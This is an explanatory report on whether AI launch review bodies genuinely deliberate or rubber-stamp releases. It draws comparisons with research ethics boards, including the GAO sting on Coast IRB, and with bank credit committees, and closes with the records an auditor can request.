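Microsoft says it has declined to build and deploy specific AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. It also limits some uses in advance. Its submission to the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes a list of "restricted uses" that the Office of Responsible AI updates from time to time. Ruling out some proposals in advance would leave reviewers with fewer to refuse.

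### Projects turned down at Google and IBM

In September 2020 Google's cloud business considered using AI to help a financial firm decide whom to lend money to. It turned the project down after weeks of internal discussion because the system could perpetuate biases about race and gender. The Reuters story that describes this decision, published as Insurance Journal's *INSIGHT* (2021), also covers three others:

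- Google had blocked new features for analyzing emotions since early 2020, because it feared they would be culturally insensitive.
- Microsoft had restricted software that imitates voices.
- IBM had rejected a customer's request for an advanced facial recognition system.

Panels of executives or other leaders made these decisions. Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), another version of the story, adds that IBM's ethics board had begun discussing how to police implants and wearable devices that connect brains to computers.

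The lending and facial recognition cases are good evidence that a company will sometimes turn down a paying customer for ethical reasons. But Reuters learned about these decisions from interviews with the companies' AI ethics chiefs, who had a strong incentive to mention cases that made their panels look effective. Four examples are also little evidence of how often the panels approved projects. Google had been checking its work against its AI principles since 2018, yet the dispute over Bard in 2023 suggests its reviewers had less influence over a product the company urgently wanted.

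### Meta's plan to automate reviews

NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of the privacy and social risks of product changes. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complex issues. But according to NPR, internal documents showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

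An automated review can be a real check, because software can apply a fixed rule every time, even when a manager is in a hurry. But it depends on honest answers from a team that wants to launch, and it is likely to miss harms the questionnaire doesn't cover. Counting the instant approvals would also inflate Meta's approval rate.

### Comparing the records with a model launch

The table brings together the available counts. A dash means that the figures described above do not include that number.

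| Review body and period | Submissions | Approved | Sent back or given conditions | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, first year | 41 | 41 | 16 | 0 |
| Stanford, 2020 to November 2024 | Over 160 | – | – | – |
| West Midlands, April 2019 to September 2020 | 18 | Police or commissioner decide | Advice only | No power to refuse |
| NeurIPS, 2021 | – | – | A small number | 1 |
| NeurIPS, 2022 | About 10,800 (474 flagged) | – | 4, including any refusals | Up to 4 |
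| NeurIPS, 2023 | About 13,300 (502 flagged) | – | – | – |
| Microsoft Sensitive Uses, 2019 to June 2026 | Over 1,900 | – | – | – |
| Microsoft generative AI reviews, July 2025 to June 2026 | Nearly 2,500 | – | – | – |
| Cases in the 2021 Reuters story | – | – | 1 | 3 |

Stanford's review resembles the launch review of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) in two ways. The panel handles few enough cases to discuss the difficult ones properly, and researchers can't ignore it because they need the money. But the financial stakes are far lower. The proposals it had reviewed by late 2024 were worth about $420,000 each on average, and the institute could give the money from a refused project to someone else. An AI developer that blocks a launch can't redirect the money it has already spent on the model.

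The Stanford panel also reviews projects before the research begins, when the team can fix most problems by changing the plan. Its lack of refusals is therefore less suspicious than it would be for a body that reviews finished models.

The West Midlands committee has roughly the same formal power as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, since both make recommendations that the people in charge can reject. A bad police tool can seriously harm the people it wrongly identifies, but a frontier model may reach hundreds of millions of users. The police don't depend on selling their tools, so they should find it easier to accept a delay than an AI company would. If they have often disregarded the committee's advice anyway, that would be a bad sign for advisers inside a company with a launch date to meet. The committee publishes its minutes, so outsiders can at least compare its advice with what the police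 did.

NeurIPS is a poor comparison for a developer's launch review. It handles thousands of submissions a year, and a rejection hurts the authors while the conference loses almost nothing. A developer's reviewers work for the company that would lose sales if they blocked a release.

Microsoft's reviewers are in that position too, so its program is the closest match, and a count of its refusals would be the most useful of the figures missing from the table. But most of the products it reviews are much smaller than a frontier model, and Microsoft usually loses just one contract when it declines a custom system. Even frequent refusals would therefore be weak evidence that it would hold back a flagship model.

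## What do research ethics boards show about approval and refusal?

Research ethics boards rarely refuse a study, but they ask for changes to a large share of the studies they review. Researchers have been counting the boards' decisions since 1969. They have also recorded board meetings and, a few times, sent boards bad proposals to see how they would respond. No AI review body has had as much outside scrutiny.

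### What an institutional review board does

In the United States, research ethics boards are called institutional review boards, or IRBs. In 1974, Congress made them a condition of federal health research funding, after the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for drug and medical device trials, whoever pays for the trials.

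*Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, describes how these boards review studies. Before a study starts, the researchers send the board a protocol (a detailed plan) and the consent form that participants will sign. The board has at least five members, including a non-scientist, and members may not review a study in which they have a conflict of interest. They must check that the researchers have minimized the risks, will choose participants fairly and will tell them enough to decide whether to take part. The risks must also be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits.

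A research ethics board can approve a study, require changes or refuse it, and the research can't begin until the board approves. The board has far more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. A majority of its members must meet to consider a risky study and must review it again at least once a year. For a low-risk study, one experienced member can do an expedited review alone.

Most boards belong to a university or a hospital. Independent boards have no ties to the organizations that run or sponsor the research, and many charge for their reviews. Their share of research on experimental drugs rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021.

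UK research ethics committees do similar work. They give a favourable, unfavourable or provisional opinion. A provisional opinion means the committee wants more information or changes first.

### How often boards refuse

The American figures in the table come from the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, and the British ones come from *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?* The Spanish figures come from *Characterization of Factors Predicting a Favorable Opinion of Research Applications*, and the Austrian ones come from *The role of institutional ethics committees in Austria*. A dash marks a missing figure.

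| Boards | Applications | Approved at once | Changes, comments or further review | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 US institutions, 1974–75 | – | 44% | 50% | – |
| One US teaching hospital (published 1984) | 168 | 28% | 72% | 0 |
| US political science research (published 1987) | 181 | 88% | 12% | 0 |
| 24 UK committees, 2012–13 | 1,442 | 26–33% | – | – |
| La Rioja, Spain, 2019–20 | 125 | 45% | 48% | 7% |
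| An Austrian university, 2018–23 | about 450 | 2% | 68% | – |

Two of the three sets with a count of refusals have none, like the first year of Stanford's Ethics and Society Review. One of the two is from a teaching hospital, whose board refused no studies but deferred 13 of the 168, usually because the design was weak, the participants had too little protection or the consent form had major problems. Researchers revised and resubmitted nine, which the board approved, and dropped the other four. If they dropped those four because of the board's objections, the board in effect stopped 2.4% of the studies without refusing any.

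Some refusals are only temporary. *Cross-sectional analysis of UK research studies in 2015* started from 1,814 British applications and removed 32 as duplicates, because researchers had resubmitted an identical or nearly identical application after a committee gave an unfavourable opinion. The Spanish figure of 7% covers only the first review, so some of those nine studies may have gone ahead later.

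The share of studies approved at once ranges from 2% in Austria to 88% for American political science, and varies far more than the share refused. Political scientists mostly ask people questions, which is less dangerous than testing a drug, and the Austrian committee may attach a small request to almost every study. A high rate of required changes means little unless we know what the changes were, and the same is true of conditions on an AI launch.

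The oldest record, a 1969 survey of 300 American medical boards, comes closest to showing rubber-stamping, with 34% of boards never having changed or rejected a project. The survey relied on an interview with one person at each institution, who may have forgotten or not known about some cases. By 1974–75, boards required changes or more information for half of all projects, and 14% of boards had changed every study they reviewed.

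### What boards ask researchers to change

Most of the changes in 1974–75 concerned consent forms and the process of getting consent. They don't seem to have helped much. According to the National Academies, the researchers found no significant difference, on average, in how readable or complete the forms were before and after review.

More than thirty years later, boards were still concentrating on consent. For *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?* (2012), Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues recorded 20 meetings at ten leading academic medical centers between 2006 and 2009. They coded the discussion of each study and compared it with what federal rules required board members to consider. Members discussed consent in 102 of 104 reviews, and in 92 they questioned it or asked for changes.

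The boards' reviews were less thorough about risk. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, which summarizes the results, reports that 21% of the reviews of studies with more than minimal risk did not cover ways to reduce that risk. Half of the reviews did not compare the risks with the benefits, although that comparison is one of the board's main duties.

A board hasn't necessarily neglected a point just because its members don't discuss it in a meeting. Staff may have settled it beforehand, or the members may all have thought the balance was obviously acceptable. Lidz told Relias Media, in *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, that the discussions were thoughtful and serious but "sometimes don't cover everything". He proposed letting staff handle matters such as privacy with a checklist, so that members had more time for safety.

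A consent form is also easier to criticize than a risk, because any member can spot a confusing sentence but only a specialist can tell that a dose is too high. Missing paperwork is easy to spot too. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* quotes a letter in which the committee complained that an appendix did not correspond to the study, and asked the researchers to state the study's name and explain how they would keep data confidential. These requests are fair, but researchers could meet them without changing what happens to any participant, except perhaps how they handle the participant's data.

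The number of people who take part in the discussion also matters, because a unanimous vote of seven may reflect only one person's judgment if the others follow an assigned reviewer. In *The silent majority*, Candilis, Lidz and colleagues studied how often members other than the chair and the assigned reviewers speak. Boards often have many more than five members, and anecdotes had suggested that the chair and the assigned reviewers contributed most.

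### Sending boards a bad proposal

In a seeded test, someone submits a deliberately flawed proposal to see whether the review body catches it. This avoids the main difficulty with approval rates, because the tester knows that a careful reviewer should object.

In an early study, published in 1982, Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz sent the same three protocols to 32 boards at major American universities with medical colleges, and 22 agreed to review them. Each protocol had serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. A substantial number of boards approved the flawed designs, according to the National Academies. Most objected to the consent forms but didn't consistently find the same faults.

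The boards apparently knew they were taking part in a study, and ten others had declined. Both facts should have made the results look better than ordinary practice. However, the chair of one participating board argued that judging scientific design wasn't a board's job. If so, approving a badly designed study is not always a failure. But a study that can't answer its question exposes people to risk for nothing, and the teaching hospital's board deferred some studies for that reason.

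British researchers later sent a real trial, called WHEAT, to several committees to see whether their opinions agreed. If two committees disagree about a real trial, at least one may be wrong, but this kind of test can't show which. A test with a planted flaw can, because the tester already knows the right answer.

For the best-known seeded test, GAO investigators secretly invented a medical device company, a researcher and a gel called Adhesiabloc in 2008. Their plan called for surgeons to pour a liter of the gel into a woman's abdomen after an operation, supposedly to help her heal. The investigators sent the plan to three independent boards (Kutz 2009, *Human Subjects Research*).

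Two of the boards asked questions the investigators couldn't answer. One asked for the results of the animal tests that the protocol mentioned, and the other asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record his incisions. A member of one board later called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The investigators withdrew the protocol from both boards.

The third board, Coast IRB of Colorado Springs, first approved the study on one substantial condition, that the consent form be understandable to someone with a fifth-grade reading level. The investigators rewrote the form using medical information from the internet, and the board approved the study by seven votes to none. The board described the gel in its minutes as "probably very safe" and stated that no risk assessment was necessary, because it believed a false claim that the FDA had already cleared the gel for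 sale. A search of the FDA's public database would have found no such clearance.

The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), the transcript of a March 2009 hearing, explains how the vote came about. A doctor on the board asked whether the FDA had really approved the gel, but wrote to his colleagues that the answer wouldn't affect his recommendation. The chair voted for the study without reading the whole protocol, relying on the recommendation of the doctor with primary responsibility for the study.

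Coast asked for a change that had nothing to do with the danger, and approved the study after the applicant made it. In a table of outcomes, that decision would look like good practice.

Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, told the hearing that the company had been "hoodwinked". In a press release carried by Applied Clinical Trials, *Coast IRB Tells Congressional Committee Sting Operation Was Illegal and Harmful* (2009), Coast added that no real client had ever defrauded it. Ethics boards normally trust the documents they receive, and none of the three boards questioned the fake researcher's résumé or medical license. But the two stricter boards still objected, because the study would have been dangerous even if every document had been real.

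Dueber also said that an outside expert considered the gel safe. Joanne Less, an FDA official, said the maker of such a risky device would have needed the FDA's permission as well as the board's. That safeguard depended on the company honestly applying, and this one had forged the document that would have excused it from doing so.

The test was too small to show how common such failures are, because one approval out of three is consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 91%. GAO had also deliberately chosen boards that asked for little paperwork. The test is still good evidence that a board can follow its procedure, hold a vote and keep minutes without examining the main risk.

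### Coast's record before the test

Coast gave the House Committee on Energy and Commerce documents listing 356 proposals over five years, all of which its board had approved. Each proposal had seven votes, and only one of the 2,492 votes was against. Dueber disputed the figures, saying that Coast had approved more studies than that and that the list might cover only studies it had audited. He also said that some of those audits had overturned the original approvals.

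If the list was complete, the rule of three puts Coast's true refusal rate below about 0.8%. But the teaching hospital's board also refused none of its 168 studies, and it clearly did some work. The lack of refusals is therefore a poor way to tell the two boards apart.

The two boards differ more clearly in how often their members disagreed. The hospital's board was unanimous in 97% of cases. At that rate, Coast's members would have disagreed on about 11 of the 356 proposals, but they disagreed on only one. This comparison is rough because the boards may have reviewed different kinds of research, but the gap would still have been a reason to look at Coast more closely.

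Coast's members did sometimes object. FDA's *Warning Letter* (2008) describes a dispute in March 2007 over an advertisement to recruit patients for a drug trial, which the board found coercive. The board approved the advertisement with changes on 1 March, but when the sponsor sent it back, the board refused it on 8 March and again on 15 March. Each time, the board or its chair suggested acceptable wording.

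On 19 March the chief executive at the time, Dueber's predecessor, appointed a new board member and told him to review the advertisement alone. The new member approved it that day in its original form. The chief executive told the FDA that he hadn't known about the board's decisions, although minutes and e-mails indicated that he had.

None of this appears in the count of 356 approvals, because the count covers studies and this was an advertisement. The board had deliberated and refused, and management got around it. The minutes of the first meeting didn't record that the board had asked for changes, so an outsider reading only the minutes would have missed its first objection.

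The FDA suspended Coast's use of expedited review, and the company responded with a corrective plan and more staff training. Seven months after the warning letter, the board approved the fake gel. Inspectors had found violations of procedure, but fixing them did not make the members read protocols more carefully.

The test, unlike the inspections, led Coast to agree in April 2009 to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies. Pharmaceutical Processing World's *FDA Imposes Restrictions on Coast IRB due to Violations* (2009) links this step to about 300 active studies and 3,000 investigators. Two weeks later Coast was going out of business, according to Koustas's *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* (2009).

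### Boards that charge for reviews

Coast had commercial reasons to be quick and agreeable. Its board normally voted within 48 hours of being sent a protocol. Coast also offered new customers a coupon for a free first review, worth $1,300, and invited them to compare its service with another board's. GAO's investigators chose Coast partly because of the coupon. Dueber said that the coupon dated from before his time and that Coast no longer used it.

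A company that dislikes one board's answer can try another, a practice known as IRB shopping. In 2002 the US government considered making researchers disclose earlier decisions, but it dropped the idea in 2006. Less told the hearing that the FDA had received 55 comments on the proposal and found little reason for concern, and that companies sometimes use several boards just to start sooner. But a real company in GAO's position could have ignored the two boards that objected and relied on Coast's approval, and Coast would not have learned about the objections.

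GAO also set up a fake board, whose president was a three-legged dog named Trooper. The board advertised fast approval, and a real company sent it a protocol for a trial involving surgery. When asked why, a research coordinator mentioned the low price and quick turnaround.

Customers can also punish a lax board by leaving. According to The Gray Sheet's *Coast IRB closes doors*, several major clients, reportedly including the biotech company Genentech, left Coast after its problems became public. A drug company has a lot to lose if the approval behind its trial turns out to be worthless. But without GAO's test, these clients might never have known about the problems.

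Inspection results weakly support the suspicion that paid boards are worse. Between 2010 and 2021, the FDA found its most serious class of violation in 4% of all inspections but in 7% of those at independent boards, according to GAO. The rate was 10% at boards run by private organizations for their own research. Most of the serious findings concerned poor minutes or missing written procedures, so they are little evidence of whether paid boards approve more dangerous studies. Office of Senator Warren (2023) argued that private equity firms' purchases of boards had made conflicts of interest worse, but nobody has measured the effect on decisions.

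University boards also face pressure, but from colleagues rather than customers. In the 1974–75 survey, researchers and board members tended to think less of boards that asked for more information or changes. A reviewer who wants to be popular therefore has a reason to ask for little, even if no money is involved.

### Do the boards protect anyone?

After fifty years of ethics review, nobody knows how much it protects participants. In the same survey, at least 96% of board members and researchers agreed that review had protected participants to some extent. But the members were judging their own work, and even slight protection would count as "some extent".

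In the 1990s, a federal committee investigating Cold War radiation experiments examined 125 recent studies that federal agencies had approved and funded. Two people read the documents for each study and rated their ethical concerns from 1 (none) to 5 (serious). The National Academies report that 14% of the studies scored 4 or 5, and that all of those involved more than minimal risk. One common fault was a consent form that suggested patients might benefit from an experimental drug when this was very unlikely. It is discouraging that misleading forms got through, because boards discuss consent forms more than anything else.

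Those ratings describe what was left after review, so they can't show its counterfactual effect.

GAO found in 2023 that the two federal agencies overseeing the boards had never assessed how well the boards protect people. It concluded that there was no validated way to measure this, citing four reviews of the research, including one by Abbott and Grady from 2011. Officials had considered a national database of injuries and other medical problems in studies, which might have let them compare boards, but dropped the idea after critics doubted that the figures would be valid. A board that reviews cancer trials would look worse than one that reviews sleep studies, however careful it was.

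Penn LDI's *Evaluating the Quality of Research Ethics Review and Oversight* describes an analysis of ten tools for rating boards. GAO's suggestions included sending boards mock protocols and having outsiders audit their meetings. The health department consulted its advisers and held public meetings. GAO marked the recommendation as implemented, although the department had not adopted any new measure.

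The FDA found that independent boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Ethics boards influence research mostly through the changes they require, and the same is probably true of AI launch reviews. But changes to wording protect people less in a launch review. A patient can read a clearer consent form and say no, whereas the victims of a cyberattack never agreed to use the model, so a clearer system card does nothing for them. An auditor counting an AI review body's conditions should therefore separate those that limit what the model can do, or who can use it, from those that only improve the description of the model.

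Payment is a concern in both fields. An AI developer pays its own reviewers and chooses most of its outside testers, so it could pick testers who rarely object before the review starts. Anthropic partly guards against this by requiring its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve outside reviewers. A developer can also bypass its own reviewers, much as Coast's chief executive did and as Microsoft reportedly did when it tested GPT-4 in India.

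Ethics boards differ from AI launch reviews in other ways. The law requires their approval for most medical research, so a researcher who skips it risks losing funding or facing action by the FDA. The boards also see proposals before the work begins, as Stanford's panel does. They review enough similar studies for researchers to learn what a board will accept, much as government lawyers learn what the surveillance court will accept.

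The US also has about 2,300 boards, so a tester can send one proposal to several. GAO could show that Coast had been careless partly because two other boards saw the same plan and objected. A frontier model normally goes through one company's review, and outsiders never find out what a stricter reviewer would have decided.

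## What do bank credit committees show?

An independent reviewer can make loans much safer. At one large European bank, requiring a risk manager's approval cut mortgage defaults by more than half. Researchers can measure this effect because banks learn within a year or two which borrowers have stopped paying. Researchers have also found loan officers adjusting their paperwork to get past the reviewer.

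### From loan officer to risk manager

A loan officer meets the customer, collects the documents and enters the figures into the bank's computer. Lending more usually improves an officer's pay or chances of promotion. Officers can often approve a safe loan themselves, but they must send a riskier one to a risk manager or a credit committee, who may approve it, refuse it or change its terms.

A product team at an AI company is in much the same position as the loan officer. The team knows the product best, wants to launch it and supplies much of the evidence the reviewers see.

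Banks deliberately separate finding loans from rating them. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) describes a lender where the manager who rates a loan is never the officer who found it. Officers there look for deals that the managers are likely to rate well, a form of anticipatory compliance. Under guidance from the Bank for International Settlements, a bank's board members should also not override its process for granting credit. OpenAI's leadership, by contrast, may go ahead before the Safety Advisory Group has finished its review.

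### Two committees with the same approval rate

Suppose committees at two branches, North and South, each approve 950 of 1,000 applications and refuse the other 50, an approval rate of 95%. Two years later, 19 of North's borrowers have defaulted (2%), compared with 57 of South's (6%).

If the branches had similar applicants, the results show that North judges risk better. But very different customers at each branch could also produce these results.

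| Applicants | Branch | Would default if given a loan | Of those, refused | Defaults among 950 loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | North | 60 | 41 | 19 |
| Similar | South | 60 | 3 | 57 |
| Different | North | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| Different | South | 100 | 43 | 57 |

If North and South have similar applicants, South's committee does no better than chance, since picking 50 applicants at random would also catch three bad risks on average. If their applicants differ, North's committee does no better than chance and South's catches 43 of 100.

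The bank sees only the last column, because an applicant it refuses has no loan to default on. It also can't easily tell why North's applicants are safer. They may live in a richer town, or anticipatory compliance may have kept weak applications away from the committee. In the second case, the committee would deserve some credit even though its refusals look random.

Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing loans with the same risk score. *Gender and Credit Risk* (Reynal-Querol and Montalvo) did so with nearly half a million loans and found that delinquency was around 15% lower on those handled by female officers. The correction is only partial because a score leaves out whatever the officer noticed in person.

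An average also hides the loans a committee nearly refused. In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), borrowers whom lenders had only just approved defaulted 1 to 6 percentage points more often than the average borrower in their group. Those borderline loans are better evidence of where a committee draws the line than its many easy approvals.

### What a risk manager's approval changed

Berg (2015), in *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, had a better way to separate the reviewers' effect from the quality of the applicants. He studied about 76,000 mortgage applications at a major European bank between February 2008 and September 2011. The bank's computer rated each application and calculated the loan as a share of the home's value. Officers could approve the safer applications themselves. The other 11% went to risk managers, who worked in a single city, never spoke to customers and usually decided within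 a day or two. The risk managers accepted about 80% of the applications they reviewed.

The bank sent its riskier cases to the risk managers, and 3.18% of the loans they approved defaulted within two years, against 2.81% of the loans that needed no review. Because the two groups differed in risk, the higher default rate doesn't show that the risk managers judged badly.

In May 2009 the bank began requiring their approval for more loans, so Berg could compare defaults before and after. The table covers loans worth 90–100% of the home's value, using figures from Berg's 2014 presentation of the study. A higher rating means a riskier borrower.

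| Rating | Risk manager's approval | Defaults before May 2009 | Defaults from May 2009 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | Not required | 5.26% | 3.42% | 35% |
| 5 | Not required | 9.36% | 4.36% | 53% |
| 6 | Required from May 2009 | 14.15% | 2.54% | 82% |
| 7 | Required from May 2009 | 17.44% | 3.46% | 80% |
| 8 | Required from May 2009 | 15.97% | 4.84% | 70% |

Defaults fell in every row as the economy improved, but they fell most where the review was new. After allowing for the general improvement, Berg estimated that the review cut the odds of default by almost 60%. After the change, a risk manager checked borrowers rated 6 but not those rated 5, and the borrowers rated 6 defaulted less often, although they looked riskier on paper.

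Officers could have biased this comparison by changing a customer's figures to avoid the review. The bank's system had kept the first figures they entered, so Berg sorted the loans by those. The estimated effect fell only slightly, from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

It is less clear how the risk managers achieved this. If they cut the default rate from 5% to 2.5% by refusing one application in five, 15% of the refused applicants would have defaulted. Berg also gives that figure, but his own formula gives 10% because it assumes that the review stopped a third of loans, and nobody can check either figure.

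Officers may also have prepared better applications because they knew someone would look for faults. Berg compares the risk manager to the devil's advocate, the Catholic official who argued against making a candidate a saint. He notes that candidates were rarely rejected, but that the official's presence was enough to "enforce appropriate behavior".

### A committee that refused one loan in 298

*The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) reports a randomized trial with credit committees at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small businesses. Each committee included the officer who had collected the information, the branch manager and one or two specialists. If the members couldn't decide, they passed the case to a regional manager or sent the officer back for more information.

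The trial covered 1,421 applications at eight branches over four months. The researchers randomly chose which applications came with a credit score, a computer's estimate of the chance of default. The score used only information already in the file. Committees saw the score from the start for some of these applications. For others, they had to make a provisional decision first, knowing that they would see the score straight afterwards.

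| Outcome | Without a score | Estimated effect of a score |
|---|---|---|
| Committee reached a decision | 89% | Up 4.6 points |
| Passed to the regional manager | 4.8% | Down 2.3 points |
| Sent back for more information | 6.3% | Down 1.7 points |
| Time spent on each application | 4.7 minutes | Up 0.8 minutes |

About three quarters of the increase in decisions came before the members had seen the score. They had learned nothing new about the borrower, so the prospect of the score must have changed how they used what they already knew. Paravisini and Schoar couldn't establish why. Members may have been more willing to decide when they would soon have a score to justify the decision.

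The effect on loan quality is less certain. The trial itself found no clear change in defaults. When the researchers compared the eight branches with similar ones elsewhere, defaults were 1.2 percentage points lower during the trial, but the evidence was borderline.

Without a credit score, the committees refused only one of the 298 applications they decided, but they often changed the size of the loan. Paravisini and Schoar put the share of loans changed at 92% in their text and about 70% in a table, and the average change was 17% of the amount requested. Officers had also dropped weak applicants earlier and advised risky ones to ask for less.

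But the committees were not independent. The officer who brought an application helped decide it, and members' bonuses rose with both the amount the branch lent and how well the loans performed. The trial did not test whether outsiders would have refused more applications.

New England banks in the early nineteenth century lent heavily to their own directors and the directors' associates. In *Committee Structure and the Success of Connected Lending*, Meissner argues that this was workable when many people took part in the decision, because self-serving loans were harder to approve at banks that required more votes from a committee of a given size.

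### Gaming the review

Loan officers also adapt to a reviewer in ways the bank doesn't want. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) examined 10,568 credit ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks. A computer calculated part of each rating from the firm's accounts. The loan officer then answered seven questions on matters such as the quality of the firm's management, and could override the result by giving a written reason. More than three quarters of the ratings needed approval from a credit officer, who could correct them.

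Officers proposed higher ratings when they knew that a credit officer would check them. The difference was about 0.2 notches on an eight-notch scale, equivalent to raising one client in five by a full notch.

The credit officers expected some rating inflation but mostly looked for it in overrides. They reversed about one override in six but hardly ever corrected a rating because of generous answers to the seven questions. Experienced loan officers relied more on those answers to inflate a rating, while newer ones used overrides. An override is easy to spot, but a credit officer who has never met the client can't easily dispute an answer that rates its management "above average".

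Most of this evidence comes from comparing banks that usually required approval with banks that rarely did, and those banks may have differed in other ways. Only one bank had many ratings that required approval and many that didn't. The effect at that bank was smaller, and it was no longer statistically clear once the researchers allowed for the officers' experience.

Brown and colleagues also used 161 defaults at two of the banks to check whether the corrections were right. Clients whom loan officers had upgraded were less likely to default, even when the upgrade needed approval. The credit officers' corrections did not predict defaults. Apparently, the loan officers raised ratings mainly for clients who deserved it, and the credit officers were discounting useful information.

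This seems to contradict Berg, but the reviewers in the two studies did different work. Mortgage decisions depend largely on documents a stranger can check, such as a payslip or a valuation, while judgements of a small firm's prospects depend more on the loan officer's impressions. Brown and colleagues also studied adjustments to ratings rather than refusals, and a reviewer who is poor at choosing between adjacent ratings may still stop a terrible loan.

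People still game the process when a fixed rule replaces the reviewer. Berg, Puri and Rocholl, in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied a lender that based its decisions on figures alone and rewarded loan officers for volume. Officers repeatedly entered a customer's details until the loan passed the cut-off. Loans that needed extra attempts were more likely to default.

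### When people override the recommendation

*Bounds for rating override rates* (Tasche, 2012) quotes a banking rule that requires banks to "identify overrides and separately track their performance". A bank can then check whether its staff's overrides are more accurate than its model's ratings.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,490 loans that a Chinese lender approved in 2024. An AI model recommended whether to approve each loan and on what terms, and a loan officer made the final decision. The officers lent more than the model recommended, at lower interest rates and for longer. Their changes raised profit by an average of about 0.2% of the amount lent, but made about 43% of the loans less profitable.

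The company assigned applications to officers at random, so no officer could pick the easy ones. Officers did worse when they came from the borrower's home town, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and during the busiest hours of the day. *Making Sense of Soft Information*, a study of a US credit union, also found that loans based on officers' impressions turned out worse when the officers were busy.

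In July 2024 the Chinese lender began judging its officers explicitly on how their loans turned out, as well as on how many they approved. After that, personal ties and pressure to approve loans did less damage, but tiredness did more.

These results have a large gap because Chen and colleagues saw only approved loans. Privacy law prevented the lender from keeping information about rejected applicants. The researchers also had to estimate what each loan would have earned on the model's terms.

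### Does the comparison with AI hold?

An AI developer could not repeat Berg's study on its major models because it launches too few. A researcher needs about 900 reviewed cases and 900 unreviewed ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in failures from 5% to 2.5%. A developer with five major launches a year would take 360 years to produce that many cases.

Failure is also harder to define for an AI release than for a loan. Berg's bank counted a loan as in default if the borrower was 90 days late or unlikely to pay, and it knew which loan had failed. If criminals use AI to plan an attack, investigators may never learn which model helped, or whether the criminals would have managed without it. The damage may come years after the launch and falls mostly on people outside the AI company, whereas Berg's bank kept its mortgages and bore the losses itself.

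A bank can tolerate some bad loans because the interest on the good ones pays for them. A launch reviewer worried about a biological weapon is trying to prevent a single disaster, which good results from other launches would not offset. Ten launches without an incident may only mean that nobody has yet tried to misuse the models.

When a developer refuses to release a model, as when a bank refuses a loan, there is no outcome to show whether the refusal was right. Banks' judgments can still be checked in other ways, such as by comparing several banks' assessments of the same borrower. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues found that banks sharing a large corporate loan typically disagreed about the borrower's chance of default by 0.51 percentage points, roughly 90% of the median estimate. Disagreement that large about an established company is a reason to treat one developer's verdict on its own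 new model with some caution.

The comparison works better for smaller products and more common faults. Microsoft reviews enough generative AI products each year for researchers to study whether the reviews lead to fewer complaints or urgent repairs. If a company sent only products above a set risk score to human experts, a researcher could compare products just above and just below that score, as Berg did. Researchers would learn little about catastrophic risks from such studies.

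Berg attributes the risk managers' success to their incentives. They saw the same documents as the loan officers but received a fixed salary and took the blame for defaults. The effect was just as large when the loan officer was experienced, so extra expertise probably wasn't the reason. Berg did not compare them with risk managers paid by volume, so the benefit of independence is an inference, though the Chinese lender's results also support it. This is relevant to AI because a safety reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch has incentives closer to the loan officer's.

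Independent reviewers still need good information. The product team at an AI company can inflate the parts of its case that reviewers are least able to check, such as its judgment of how hard a safeguard would be to defeat. It can also keep adjusting and rerunning a test until the model scores below a threshold. Berg could detect similar behavior because the bank had kept the officers' first entries. A launch reviewer who receives only the final score can't tell how many times the test was run.

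## How can an auditor tell deliberation from rubber-stamping?

An auditor can compare the records from before and after each review to see what the reviewers changed, and can submit a flawed file to see whether they catch the flaw. Both methods require access that few outsiders have. As of late 2026, no US law gives the public a right to read launch review minutes. METR, which reviews Anthropic's risk reports, sees internal material only because Anthropic allows it.

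### The records to request

The auditor should ask for the original files on every launch in a given period, because a company that picks the launches will pick flattering ones. The files should include:

- the submission, its earlier drafts and the reviewers' comments on them;
- test results with their dates, including failed and repeated runs;
- minutes and votes, with the names of those present;
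- objections and the replies to them, including e-mails and chat messages;
- conditions as the reviewers first worded them, any later changes to the wording, and proof that the team met them;
- launch plans, server bookings, advertising contracts and draft press releases;
- a log of withdrawn proposals, with the reasons the teams gave at the time.

An auditor can find the original launch date in the launch plans, which outsiders never had for GPT-6 Astra. Marketing records are especially useful because the people who wrote them weren't thinking about an audit. They can also include outside documents, such as a conference center's invoice, which a company would find harder to alter than its own minutes.

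### Timing and drafts

The auditor can start by putting the tests, the recommendation, the decision and the launch preparations on one timeline. If leaders approved a model on 10 June and the last test for dangerous abilities finished on 14 June, the approval can't have depended on that test.

Companies have to book servers and brief customers, so setting a launch date before the tests is not suspicious on its own. It looks worse if nobody planned for a bad result. The auditor should ask what the team would have done if the model had failed, and look for a document written before the tests that describes that plan.

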